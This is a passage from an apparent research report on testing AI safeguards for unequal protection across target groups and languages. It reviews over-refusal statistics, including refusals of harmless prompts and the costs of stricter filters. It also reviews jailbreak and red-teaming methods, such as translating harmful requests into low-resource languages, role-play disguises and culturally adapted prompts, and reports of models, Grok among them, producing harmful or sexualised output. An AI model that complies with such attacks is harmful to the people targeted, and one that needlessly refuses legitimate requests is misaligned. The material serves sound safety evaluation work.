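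Sending exactly the same prompt several times helps a little because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found is typically larger than the variation between questions. It doesn't reduce the chance error from the choice of prompts. Testers should average the repeats first and then treat each base request as one observation.

*Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) illustrates how repeating a few prompts can make a result look more general than it is. It reported that the model accepted 55.83% of male-specific sexual and violent prompts but only 6.67% of female-specific ones (95% confidence interval 2.19% to 11.15%). That interval is about what 120 independent answers would give, but the published rates imply that the study used only four female-specific prompts and sent each about 30 times. The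 study is therefore good evidence about those four prompts but weak evidence about any others.

Comparing many groups also produces false positives. With 41 groups there are 820 possible pairs, so at a 5% significance threshold about 41 pairs would differ significantly by chance even if the model treated every group alike. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which raises the number of prompts needed per group from 430 to about 1,300. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, offers corrections that need fewer prompts. Testers can also choose a few comparisons in advance, based on which groups they expect users to target most.

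### What tests of text models have found

Khorramrouz and Levy ran the clearest matched comparison of target groups, testing GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The models generally refused more often when the target belonged to a marginalised group.

| Trait | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists |
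| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |

The models also complied most often with requests about heterosexuals. For GPT-4o, the differences by gender were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.087). But the researchers used a test for independent answers, even though every group had the same 800 templates. A paired test might have detected a difference.

If the same pattern held for other misuses, refusals would partly offset the extra attempts that some minorities face, but would do little for women, who were among the least protected groups in the gender category. Khorramrouz and Levy also tested combinations of traits. Refusal rates for Mexican transgender men, for example, typically fell between the rates for Mexicans and for transgender men, so testers can't assume that refusal rates rise with each added trait.

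Al Hasan and Biswas found smaller gaps in some models and a very large one in another. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful output for 0.20% of hateful prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims, a fivefold ratio but a difference of only 16 in 10,000. Airavata produced harmful output for 8.99% of prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model. Over-refusal also varied by group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, and a similar Llama model once refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

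These comparisons are less reliable than a matched test, because the prompts were worded differently for each group. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted refusal rates for the share of toxic prompts about each group, but that can't correct for every difference between prompts. They also used two language models as judges, whose verdicts largely matched on refusals of harmless prompts but often differed on which replies were harmful.

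The gap between groups can shrink because a system protects one of them less. *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the ChatGPT-4o prompts on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For one pair of sexual prompts, ChatGPT-4o accepted the male-specific one 86.67% of the time and the female-specific one 6.67%. Gemini accepted them 60.00% and 56.67% of the time. The gap was smaller mainly because Gemini accepted the female-specific prompt far more often.

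All of these studies tested models that are now old, and Khorramrouz and Levy tested only in English. The studies mostly measured hateful or explicit writing about groups or unnamed people, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles requests to defraud or threaten a particular person. A developer forecasting those harms for a 2026 model needs to run its own matched test.

### What tests of image models have found

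No published study seems to have compared how often an image editor complies with matched sexual requests about different groups. The existing evidence comes from related tests.

Castleman and Korolova sent Meta's image generator suggestive requests about girls, changing only the girl's race. The generator refused less often when the girl was Black than when she was white or Asian, but the differences were not statistically significant. To avoid being blocked, they sent each prompt as few as 15 times. With 15 tries per group, a test can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 50 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both equal protection and a serious failure to protect some groups equally.

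The images that the generator did produce also differed by race. Human raters judged Black girls to be up to 2.2 years older than white girls of the same stated age, and their clothes to be slightly more revealing. Testers who record only whether a model complied would miss such differences in how harmful its output is.

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) shows that a balanced test of image editing is feasible, at least for harmless edits. The image editors lightened the skin in 72–75% of outputs for Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for white people. These results show unequal treatment, but they don't show whether safeguards against sexual edits are also unequal.

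For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested in January whether xAI's chatbot would sexualise photographs of real people. The Independent reports that the six men and three women submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports 29 of 43 in a second round, and that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused. Neither total separates images of men from images of women. Even if the 55 requests had been split evenly between the sexes, the test could have reliably detected only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more in how often Grok complied.

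A reporter for The Verge found that Grok would still undress him in his own photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. xAI may have strengthened protection only for women, but a handful of pictures of one man can't establish that.

Records of real use can't show whether a system protects each group equally unless they include refusals. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied whom Grok's sexualised images on X depicted, but counted only requests that Grok fulfilled. If most of the people depicted are women, users may have requested images of women more often, Grok may have refused those requests less often, or both.

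### What testers may not create

Evidence is lacking partly because a complete test would produce the images that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Testers are generally not allowed to create sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent.

Using invented children does not make the test legally safe. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that the US Constitution protects some kinds of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as speech, but not others, such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes a federal law that also covers obscene images of children who do not exist. Prosecutors have used the law to charge a man over images made with Stable Diffusion.

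Testers can ask adults for consent to use their photographs, as the Reuters reporters did, and then check the whole system, from a real photograph to the finished image. But volunteers are few and unrepresentative, and many edits of one person's photograph provide little more statistical information than one edit. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the procedure can harm the people depicted even if they agreed to it.

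Qiwei and colleagues instead made 648 pictures of clothed, computer-generated adults, balanced across two genders and 27 nationalities, to test whether invisible changes to a photograph can protect it from sexual editing. Such pictures would also suit a matched test of refusals, because testers can keep the clothing and setting constant and generate as many subjects as they need. Testers could not use them to find out whether a system gives extra protection to celebrities it recognises.

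Testers who allow image generation also need to define a harmful result. Qiwei and colleagues based their definition partly on the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires the image to show specified intimate parts of an identifiable person's body. That definition would exclude many degrading pictures, such as those of the humiliating poses that the Reuters reporters requested.

A third option is to test only the refusal step. The developer disconnects the image generator, sends the request and records whether the safeguards would have blocked it. This allows large matched samples without creating any images, and may be the only practical way to compare requests about girls and boys. Outsiders usually can't run this test because they can't disconnect the generator, so a single failed refusal could create an illegal image. Developers still need legal advice, since the requests themselves may be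 a legal problem in some countries. The test also doesn't show what the generator would have produced. A model might accept a request and return a harmless picture, or a later filter might block the result.

Developers can also test their classifiers, the programs that label photographs or requests, for example as involving a child. They could use ordinary photographs of clothed people, with permission, to check whether an age classifier mistakes 15-year-olds for adults more often in some ethnic groups than in others. If it does, safeguards that depend on it will protect children in those groups less. But good results on ordinary photographs don't prove that the classifier works on abusive ones, or that the rest of the system works when the classifier detects a child.

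### Authorised testing in the UK and the US

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that in November 2025 the government announced that approved technology companies and child safety charities would be able to test whether models can generate CSAM before release, which would otherwise be a crime. In a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill*, the responsible minister, Hanson (2025), extends the plan to non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. This would allow forecasters to use a matched test of complete outputs, including those depicting children, with only the rates published.

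Testers need both regulations and an authorisation before they start. According to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament, ministers may make regulations that give authorised people a defence to the relevant offences. The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but in August 2026 the official online text still marked its new offence covering CSAM image-generators as not in force. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, that offence applies to models optimised to create such material, so it is separate from the defence for people testing general-purpose models.

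American testers have had no comparable protection. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has proposed a legal "safe harbor" that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Newser reported that she was still urging Congress to act after the Grok scandal in early 2026. She compared the delay to the treatment of cybersecurity researchers, whom the Justice Department protected only in 2022, after major foreign hacks. A British authorisation would not protect a company's staff in the United States, so for any comparison involving children, an American developer would have to rely on tests of the refusal step and of its classifiers.

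## Test safeguards in the languages and settings of the people at risk

A matched test in English shows how well a model protects different groups from users who write in English, but many attackers write in other languages. A man in Kano who wants to frighten his former wife will probably write to a chatbot in Hausa, mention her street and her mosque, and send her the result. If the model refuses less often in Hausa than in English, she has less protection than a woman in Leeds whose former husband writes in English. Since at least 2023, researchers have studied how safeguards vary between languages. Their results conflict, and a gap between two languages doesn't always mean that speakers of one suffer more harm.

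### The early results and a replication

A low-resource language has little text available for training and testing AI models. Hausa is one, although tens of millions of people speak it. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time. The rate stayed below 15% in high-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. Deng and colleagues then built MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, and found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

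Those models are long obsolete, and the average gap has since almost closed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 answers. In the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), 24.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). They report that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). It would have been highly significant if they had treated every answer as independent, so they may have counted each translated prompt only once, which gives a similar *p*-value.

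The average describes few of the models well.

| Model | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus rate in high-resource languages (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.1 to −1.5 |

The first three models account for the entire average gap, and the other ten were on average 0.2 points safer in the low-resource languages. All three are open-weight, so people can run them without outside monitoring. But other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, had no gap of this kind.

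Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, which contradicts their figure for Gemini 3 Pro. They also mark Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 points as statistically significant but not Llama's gap of +17.4, so their significance tests don't reliably show which gaps are real. The newest models they tested all have successors now, so a developer should rerun the test on its own model, which takes only 3,150 prompts.

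Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of closed models, each a combination of a model and its sampling settings. They collected ten answers to each prompt, or 1.9 million in all. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Forecasters therefore can't use results from one developer's model to infer the direction or size of the gap between languages in another's.

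### What a translated prompt measures

A higher failure rate in Swahili could mean that the model is less safe in Swahili generally, or that a few prompts came out differently in translation. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes with a method from educational testing, where examiners want to know whether a question is unfair to one group of pupils or just hard. They model the chance of a safe answer as:

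P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket is the model's general safety (*θ*) plus an adjustment for how it behaves in the language (*δ*). The second is the difficulty of the prompt in English (*β*), plus the difficulty of the language for all models (*γ*), plus any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language (*τ*). The multiplier *α* reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

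Testers can use the last term, *τ*, to choose which prompts to inspect. After allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of the prompts compared were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share ranged from 17% to 27%. The hardest prompts were more often about physical crimes, such as theft and weapons, than about discrimination. If that pattern holds for other tests, a language gap measured on weapons prompts may overstate the gap for harassment.

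Some of the difficulty came from bad translation, as in a prompt where "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts they checked. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, so bad translations distort individual prompts more than the overall comparison. MultiJail also contains prompts that were harmless to begin with, such as a question about how to stop criminals using one's credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 14% of the set as benign or mostly harmless, and refusing those prompts inflates a model's safety score.

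Even an accurate translation can miss the local version of a harm. In a small sample of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of *τ*, native speakers found 12 that contained an idea foreign to the culture, such as an American racial slur, or had lost their threatening tone. A Hausa prompt about the FBI and social security numbers, for example, poorly represents what a fraudster in Kano would write.

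### Separating the language from the setting

Transcreation adapts a prompt's people, institutions and setting to a local context, as well as its language. The main part of *ROK-FORTRESS* combines translation and transcreation to measure their effects separately. Lee and colleagues, at the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, used 1,235 harmful tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information, including 233 about fraud, scams and breaches of privacy. For each of the 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions, native Korean speakers helped to produce four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). The other 565 tasks have no local references, so each has only an English and a Korean version.

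Three AI judges graded each answer on up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content, each weighted from 1 to 3. A score of 0 means the model gave nothing harmful, and 100 means it gave all the harmful content the questions covered. The scores in this example are invented.

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 40 | 36 |
| Prompt in Korean | 30 | 29 |

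Switching to Korean lowers the score by 10 points in the American setting but by only 7 in the Korean setting. A team that translated its prompts but kept the American setting would measure the 10-point drop and might wrongly apply it to Korean users writing about Korean targets.

Lee and colleagues found that the Korean versions were less dangerous, though they had expected the opposite. Across 14 models, writing in Korean lowered the score by an average of about 10 points, and moving the scene to Korea lowered it by about 4. For criminal activity, the category that includes fraud, writing in Korean lowered the score by nearly 13 points.

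Part of this effect came from how the testers wrote the prompts. Most prompts used jailbreaks, such as role-play or disguised wording, to get round a model's safeguards, and the testers had refined these tricks on American models. A trick that depends on English phrasing may stop working in Korean. Lee and colleagues therefore reduced every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. The average language effect then shrank to 0.9 points of compliance. The five closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, but the five open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often. An ordinary harasser is more likely to type a plain request than an expert jailbreak, so the results from plain requests are the better guide for most of the misuses in a forecast.

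Changing the setting from the United States to Korea made some answers safer and others more harmful. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. The average effect of the setting can therefore be small even when its effect on particular requests is large.

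### Studies that found local prompts more dangerous

*CAGE* (2026), a method for generating culturally adapted prompts, produced Korean prompts that drew harmful output more often than several baselines did. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* compared adapted prompts with direct translations in Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer. The adapted prompts succeeded more often in every language on all four models tested, by 9.3 points on average. Lee and colleagues report that *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which pairs Korean text with images edited to match, also found local prompts more dangerous.

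The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement, since the four-language comparison used small open models and Lee and colleagues tested mostly large ones. The prompts also differed. Lee's translators kept each attack intact and replaced names and institutions with Korean equivalents, whereas *CAGE* builds a new prompt around local content and *KSAFE-MM* adds questions about sensitive Korean history and social issues. Scoring seems less important. *CAGE* counts each attack as a success or a failure and *ROK-FORTRESS* grades the amount of harm, but Korean still came out safer when Lee and colleagues rescored their results as successes and failures.

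A forecaster can use both kinds of test. Swapping names while keeping the attack constant shows whether the setting changes the compliance rate. Writing prompts from scratch gives a more realistic rate, because a local attacker doesn't start from an American request.

The problem looks much larger in *IndicSafe*, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026). They had native speakers translate 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health into 12 South Asian languages, and sent the translations to ten models. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages.

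That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single odd label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). A change from "safe" to "refusal" also counts, although neither answer helps an attacker. Some disagreements are the judge's mistakes. The study is better evidence that answers vary than that speakers of any one language are in danger. Nearly one answer in five was unsafe, but most of the ten models were small or are now old.

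The reported gaps for African languages are large, but the evidence is weak. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Each language had only 14 prompts, so if the model refused five of the Igala prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 61%. The English prompts were blunt, while the others presented the same aim as folklore, history or drama, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the disguise. Faruna's program also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so it would have counted a longer refusal written in Hausa as compliance.

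Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined the internal activity of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters instead of scoring their answers. They calculated a "refusal direction" as the difference between a model's average activity on harmful English prompts and on harmless ones, then measured how much of it appeared when the prompts were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. It was less than 10% in nearly every case; the exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Literal and localised prompts gave similar results. This suggests that safety training in English doesn't carry over well to these languages in small models, but the internal measure doesn't give the compliance rate that the burden formula requires.

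Many languages have a test set but no results. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) provide 2,951 prompts in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, written in Albanian rather than translated, but they tested no models. The prompts are in standard Albanian and leave out the dialects and slang in which people often write abuse. The categories also cover more than someone forecasting harm to others needs. The largest is self-harm, where the person at risk is the user.

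### Errors in automatic scoring

Most multilingual studies use another AI model to grade the answers, because few teams can hire enough qualified readers of Javanese or Igala. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that such judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages and grade inconsistently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found high disagreement between judges in every language they tested. The judges were better at recognising overt harms such as violence than unsafe financial advice, so they may be less reliable for measuring fraud.

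In *ROK-FORTRESS*, human checks showed that a judge can be less accurate in one language than in another. Lee and colleagues scored panels of three judges on a scale where 1 means the panel finds every harmful item without a false alarm. The panel that did best on the original English answers scored 0.88 on them but 0.75 on answers to the fully Korean prompts. The team chose a panel with judges from South Korea, the United States and China, which scored at least 0.78 on every version.

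A model that barely knows a language may produce nonsense, which is another source of error because the score depends on how the tester counts it. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that open-ended tests can confuse a failure of safety with a failure of grammar, and instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) keeps open-ended answers but labels invalid ones separately. Its results for Llama-3-8B on MultiJail show how common invalid answers can be.

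| Language | Judge | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-4o | 305 | 9 | 0 |
| English | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 307 | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | GPT-4o | 88 | 129 | 94 |
| Swahili | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 111 | 133 | 71 |

GPT-4o labeled 41% of all Swahili answers unsafe, or 59% of the valid ones. Crudely counting every answer not marked safe as a failure would give 72%. The right figure for a forecast about this model is 41%, since nonsense rarely helps an attacker. But 59% is a better guess for a future model that writes good Swahili and has the same safeguards. The two judges also disagreed about which Swahili answers were invalid, while in English they agreed almost perfectly.

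Grok seemed safer in low-resource languages, but not only because it hadn't understood the prompts. Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in just 2.2% of answers, and allowing for it changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point.

Testers can correct for a judge's errors if native speakers check a sample of answers in each language. The check gives the judge's detection rate (the share of harmful answers it catches) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless answers it marks as harmful). Then:

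true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge labels 8% of answers harmful in both English and Hausa, with a false alarm rate of 1% in each. If it detects 95% of harmful answers in English but 60% in Hausa, the true rates are about 7.4% and 11.9%, a gap of more than four points that the judge's errors had hidden. Correcting for these errors requires testing the judge on a good number of harmful answers in each language, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many it misses. Zhang and colleagues validated their judge more carefully than most, but they had people check only 30 answers per language and used native speakers for only three of the ten languages.

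As with groups of targets, comparing many languages can make chance differences look like real gaps. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages with an identical error rate of 10%. The best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases each, and by 4.6 points with 400. Detecting one language that really is 10 points worse takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

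### When a language gap becomes unequal harm

All of these tests vary the language of the request, but a forecast needs to estimate the risk to the target. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in English and 15% in Hausa. If Daniel uploads a photograph of a classmate who speaks Hausa at home and types his instructions in English, the 5% rate applies, and the higher rate in Hausa does not add to her risk.

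The setting might still matter for her, and *ROK-FORTRESS* tests something close to this with English prompts that have Korean settings. All 14 models scored lower on these prompts than on the American versions, so the results give no sign that those models protect Koreans less when the attacker writes in English. But this evidence covers one wealthy, well-known country and comes mostly from prompts about security and crime, so extending it to northern Nigeria would be risky.

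**Attacker and target share a language.** The gap matters more for the man in Kano because he writes in the language he speaks with his former wife. A group's compliance rate is the average of the rates for the languages attackers use against it, weighted by how often they use each one. The next table uses the 5% and 15% rates, on the assumption that attackers always write in English about English-speaking targets.

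| Share of attempts against Hausa speakers written in Hausa | Compliance rate for Hausa-speaking targets | Ratio to English-speaking targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 7% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 13% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 15% | 3.0 |

The first column is the hardest to fill in. A developer could estimate it from harmful requests to its earlier models, but if its filters miss more of these requests in Hausa than in other languages, the estimate for Hausa will be too low. The share also depends on the type of misuse. Someone threatening a former partner will probably write in a language they both speak, while someone using an image editor needs only a few words in any language it accepts.

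Anyone with a translation tool can also send a request in a low-resource language and translate the answer back, which is the attack Yong and colleagues were testing. If attackers everywhere did this, English-speaking targets would face the 15% rate as well. Total harm would rise, while the ratio between the groups would fall back towards 1. A weak safeguard in Hausa can therefore put everyone at risk, but it produces *unequal* harm only to the extent that attackers stay in their own language.

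**Only the output has to be in the target's language.** A fraud gang can write its instructions in English and ask for messages in Hausa. The usual benchmarks don't cover this combination, so testers need to add it by keeping the instructions in English and changing only the language of the requested text. They also need to check whether the text is good enough to fool anyone.

Suppose the model complies with 4% of requests for fraudulent messages in English and 8% in Hausa. All the English messages are convincing, but only a quarter of the Hausa ones are. The model then produces usable messages for 4% of English requests and 2% of Hausa requests, so Hausa speakers are safer despite the weaker safeguard. If the next model's Hausa messages are all convincing and its safeguards stay the same, the Hausa rate rises to 8%, twice the English rate. A developer that tests only refusals would miss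 this reversal, because it comes from better language ability and refusal rates have not changed.

**Moderation has to work in the language of the post.** Someone who posts abuse on a social network may have to get past an automatic filter, whichever language they used with the chatbot. If the filter works less well in some languages, that affects the reach term of the burden formula rather than the compliance rate. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, tested five openly available systems in 11 languages on hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The next table shows the share of these statements that two of the systems missed.

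| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 40.0% |

If attackers posted 1,000 such statements in English and 1,000 in Arabic, and a platform removed whatever Qwen3Guard flagged, 86 English statements and 634 Arabic ones would remain. Arabic-speaking targets would see about seven times as much of this abuse, even if the model that wrote it had treated both languages alike.

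A larger system didn't solve the problem. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often safeguard systems ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one with similar wording, where guessing would succeed half the time. Averaged over nine languages, a small version of Qwen3Guard succeeded 65% of the time and the 8B version 81%. In Arabic the rate rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%. These systems are designed to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, so a platform's own filter may do better. Still, Sabadin and colleagues cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

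### What excessive refusal costs the speakers

A developer could close a language gap by making the model refuse more requests in the language where its safeguards are weaker, but most of the people it refused would not be attackers. Suppose Hausa speakers send 100,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 1,000 harmful ones. A stricter filter cuts compliance with the harmful requests from 10% to 5%, which prevents 50 harmful outputs. It also raises the refusal rate for harmless requests from 2% to 6%, which blocks 4,000 more of them, or 80 for every harmful output prevented.

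The woman in Kano could be among them, because she may have to quote her former husband's threats to ask how to report them, and a system that reacts to wording will treat her message much like his. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the small version of Qwen3Guard flagged roughly two-thirds of messages that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it. PolyGuard, which missed the least hate, flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic statements and 61% of the English ones. The researchers chose those statements because they resemble hate, so the rates for everyday conversation would be much lower.

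More frequent refusals explain only part of the extra safety that Lee and colleagues found in Korean. In 12 of the 14 models, the answers that were not refusals also contained less harmful material in Korean than in English. But some models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean, so testers need to run the harmless half of a matched test in every language too.

When a filter can't tell abuse from ordinary speech, changing its strictness only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Qwen3Guard ranked hateful and harmless Arabic statements little better than chance, so a stricter setting would silence more Arabic speakers and a looser one would expose more of them to abuse. Reducing both errors requires training the system to interpret the language better, using examples of abuse and harmless speech from people who use the language.

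## Choose testers who know how the people at risk are attacked

Native speakers can make a test prompt sound local, as they did for *ROK-FORTRESS*, but a tester who writes perfect Hausa may not know how a man in Kano would try to frighten his former wife. Someone who has answered calls on a helpline for abused women would know much more. Without that knowledge, a test team may measure how often a model complies with requests that real offenders seldom make.

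### Choosing scenarios, attacking and rating

Testing a safeguard involves three jobs. The first is choosing the scenarios, meaning who attacks whom, how and why. The second is attacking the system, trying different wordings until it complies or time runs out. The third is rating each reply on whether it would do harm.

Testers' own experience of being attacked is most useful for choosing scenarios. A software engineer testing for harassment might play an angry stranger who asks the model for a string of insults. A woman whose former husband has stalked her might suggest asking the model for a polite note that seems to come from her daughter's school and mentions an address she has told nobody. The note would terrify her, but few outsiders would think of testing it because it contains no insult or threat.

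A target knows only the part of her own case that reached her, though. Maya saw a picture in a group chat, but she doesn't know what Daniel typed or which tools refused him first. Someone who lost money to a fake investment saw the messages but not the script behind them, and many victims of fake images never learn that the images exist. Helpline workers have heard from many victims, and investigators who search offenders' phones can read what the offenders wrote. For fraud and fake images, developers should probably ask these people first. Targets of threats and harassment see most of the attack, so their accounts are more useful.

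Testers who attack the system need skill with models and some knowledge of how perpetrators behave, such as how long they persist and which tools they combine. People learn little of either from being victims. Ren, Cheon and Li found in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming in China, that one Chinese company recruits particularly aggressive users for its red team. These users may be good at disrupting chatbots, but they don't necessarily know how stalkers or fraudsters work.

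The best rater depends on the harm. Most adults can tell whether a picture shows a naked woman, but a message may be threatening only because of a place name or nickname that few people would recognise. With fraud, raters must judge whether a message would deceive its intended victims, and people who would fall for it can't report that because they wouldn't realise they had been fooled. Testers could instead mix generated messages with genuine ones and see whether people similar in age and background to the intended victims can tell them apart.

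### Who does the testing now

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from another field. Twenty treated the job as a search through a vast number of possible prompts for any that would break the model, and they often did not specify who was at risk.

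Participants still relied on their own judgment to decide which harms to test. One mostly used requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another's team collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Eight participants had people check some of the outputs, but most of the 22 participants gave no criteria for choosing raters.

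These interviews are weak evidence about red teams inside companies, because only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited took part. But the datasets influence more than their authors' own tests. Ten of the 22 had reused other people's prompts, along with the original definitions of harm. If the first authors never thought of the note from the school, every test built on their dataset will omit it until someone adds it.

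Company testers seem to have similar gaps. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research showing that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. Of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed, ten worked at technology companies, only two were women, and the average age was 26. When asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers, including people who believe others easily, teenagers, and only the customers of the company's own shopping platform. Two participants worked from lists of restricted words, one with 4,000 to 5,000 entries. Such a list would catch a slur but miss the note from the school.

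One of the two women said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Women are the main targets of sexual deepfakes of public figures, so the change may have brought in testers with more relevant experience. But the managers were trying to keep staff, not gain expertise. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support.

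Several of the outside testers described by leading developers specialise in other dangers. Anthropic's system card names a firm that attacked the model's defences against hacking, and SecureBio tested OpenAI's model for biological misuse. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), Google asked experts to judge its models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes work with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing psychosocial harms. Its example is how a chatbot responds to a distressed user, so the person at risk is the user and not a third party.

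Developers disclose less about who the testers are. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many red-teaming campaigns are private and produce only short summaries with few details of the method. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) observed that very few red-teaming reports gave the raters' demographics. In the earlier studies that did, most testers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women. If a summary leaves out who chose the scenarios and whether any of them had worked with victims, a reader can't tell whether a low compliance rate for harassment comes from a safe model or an unrealistic test.

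### Whether identity changes the results

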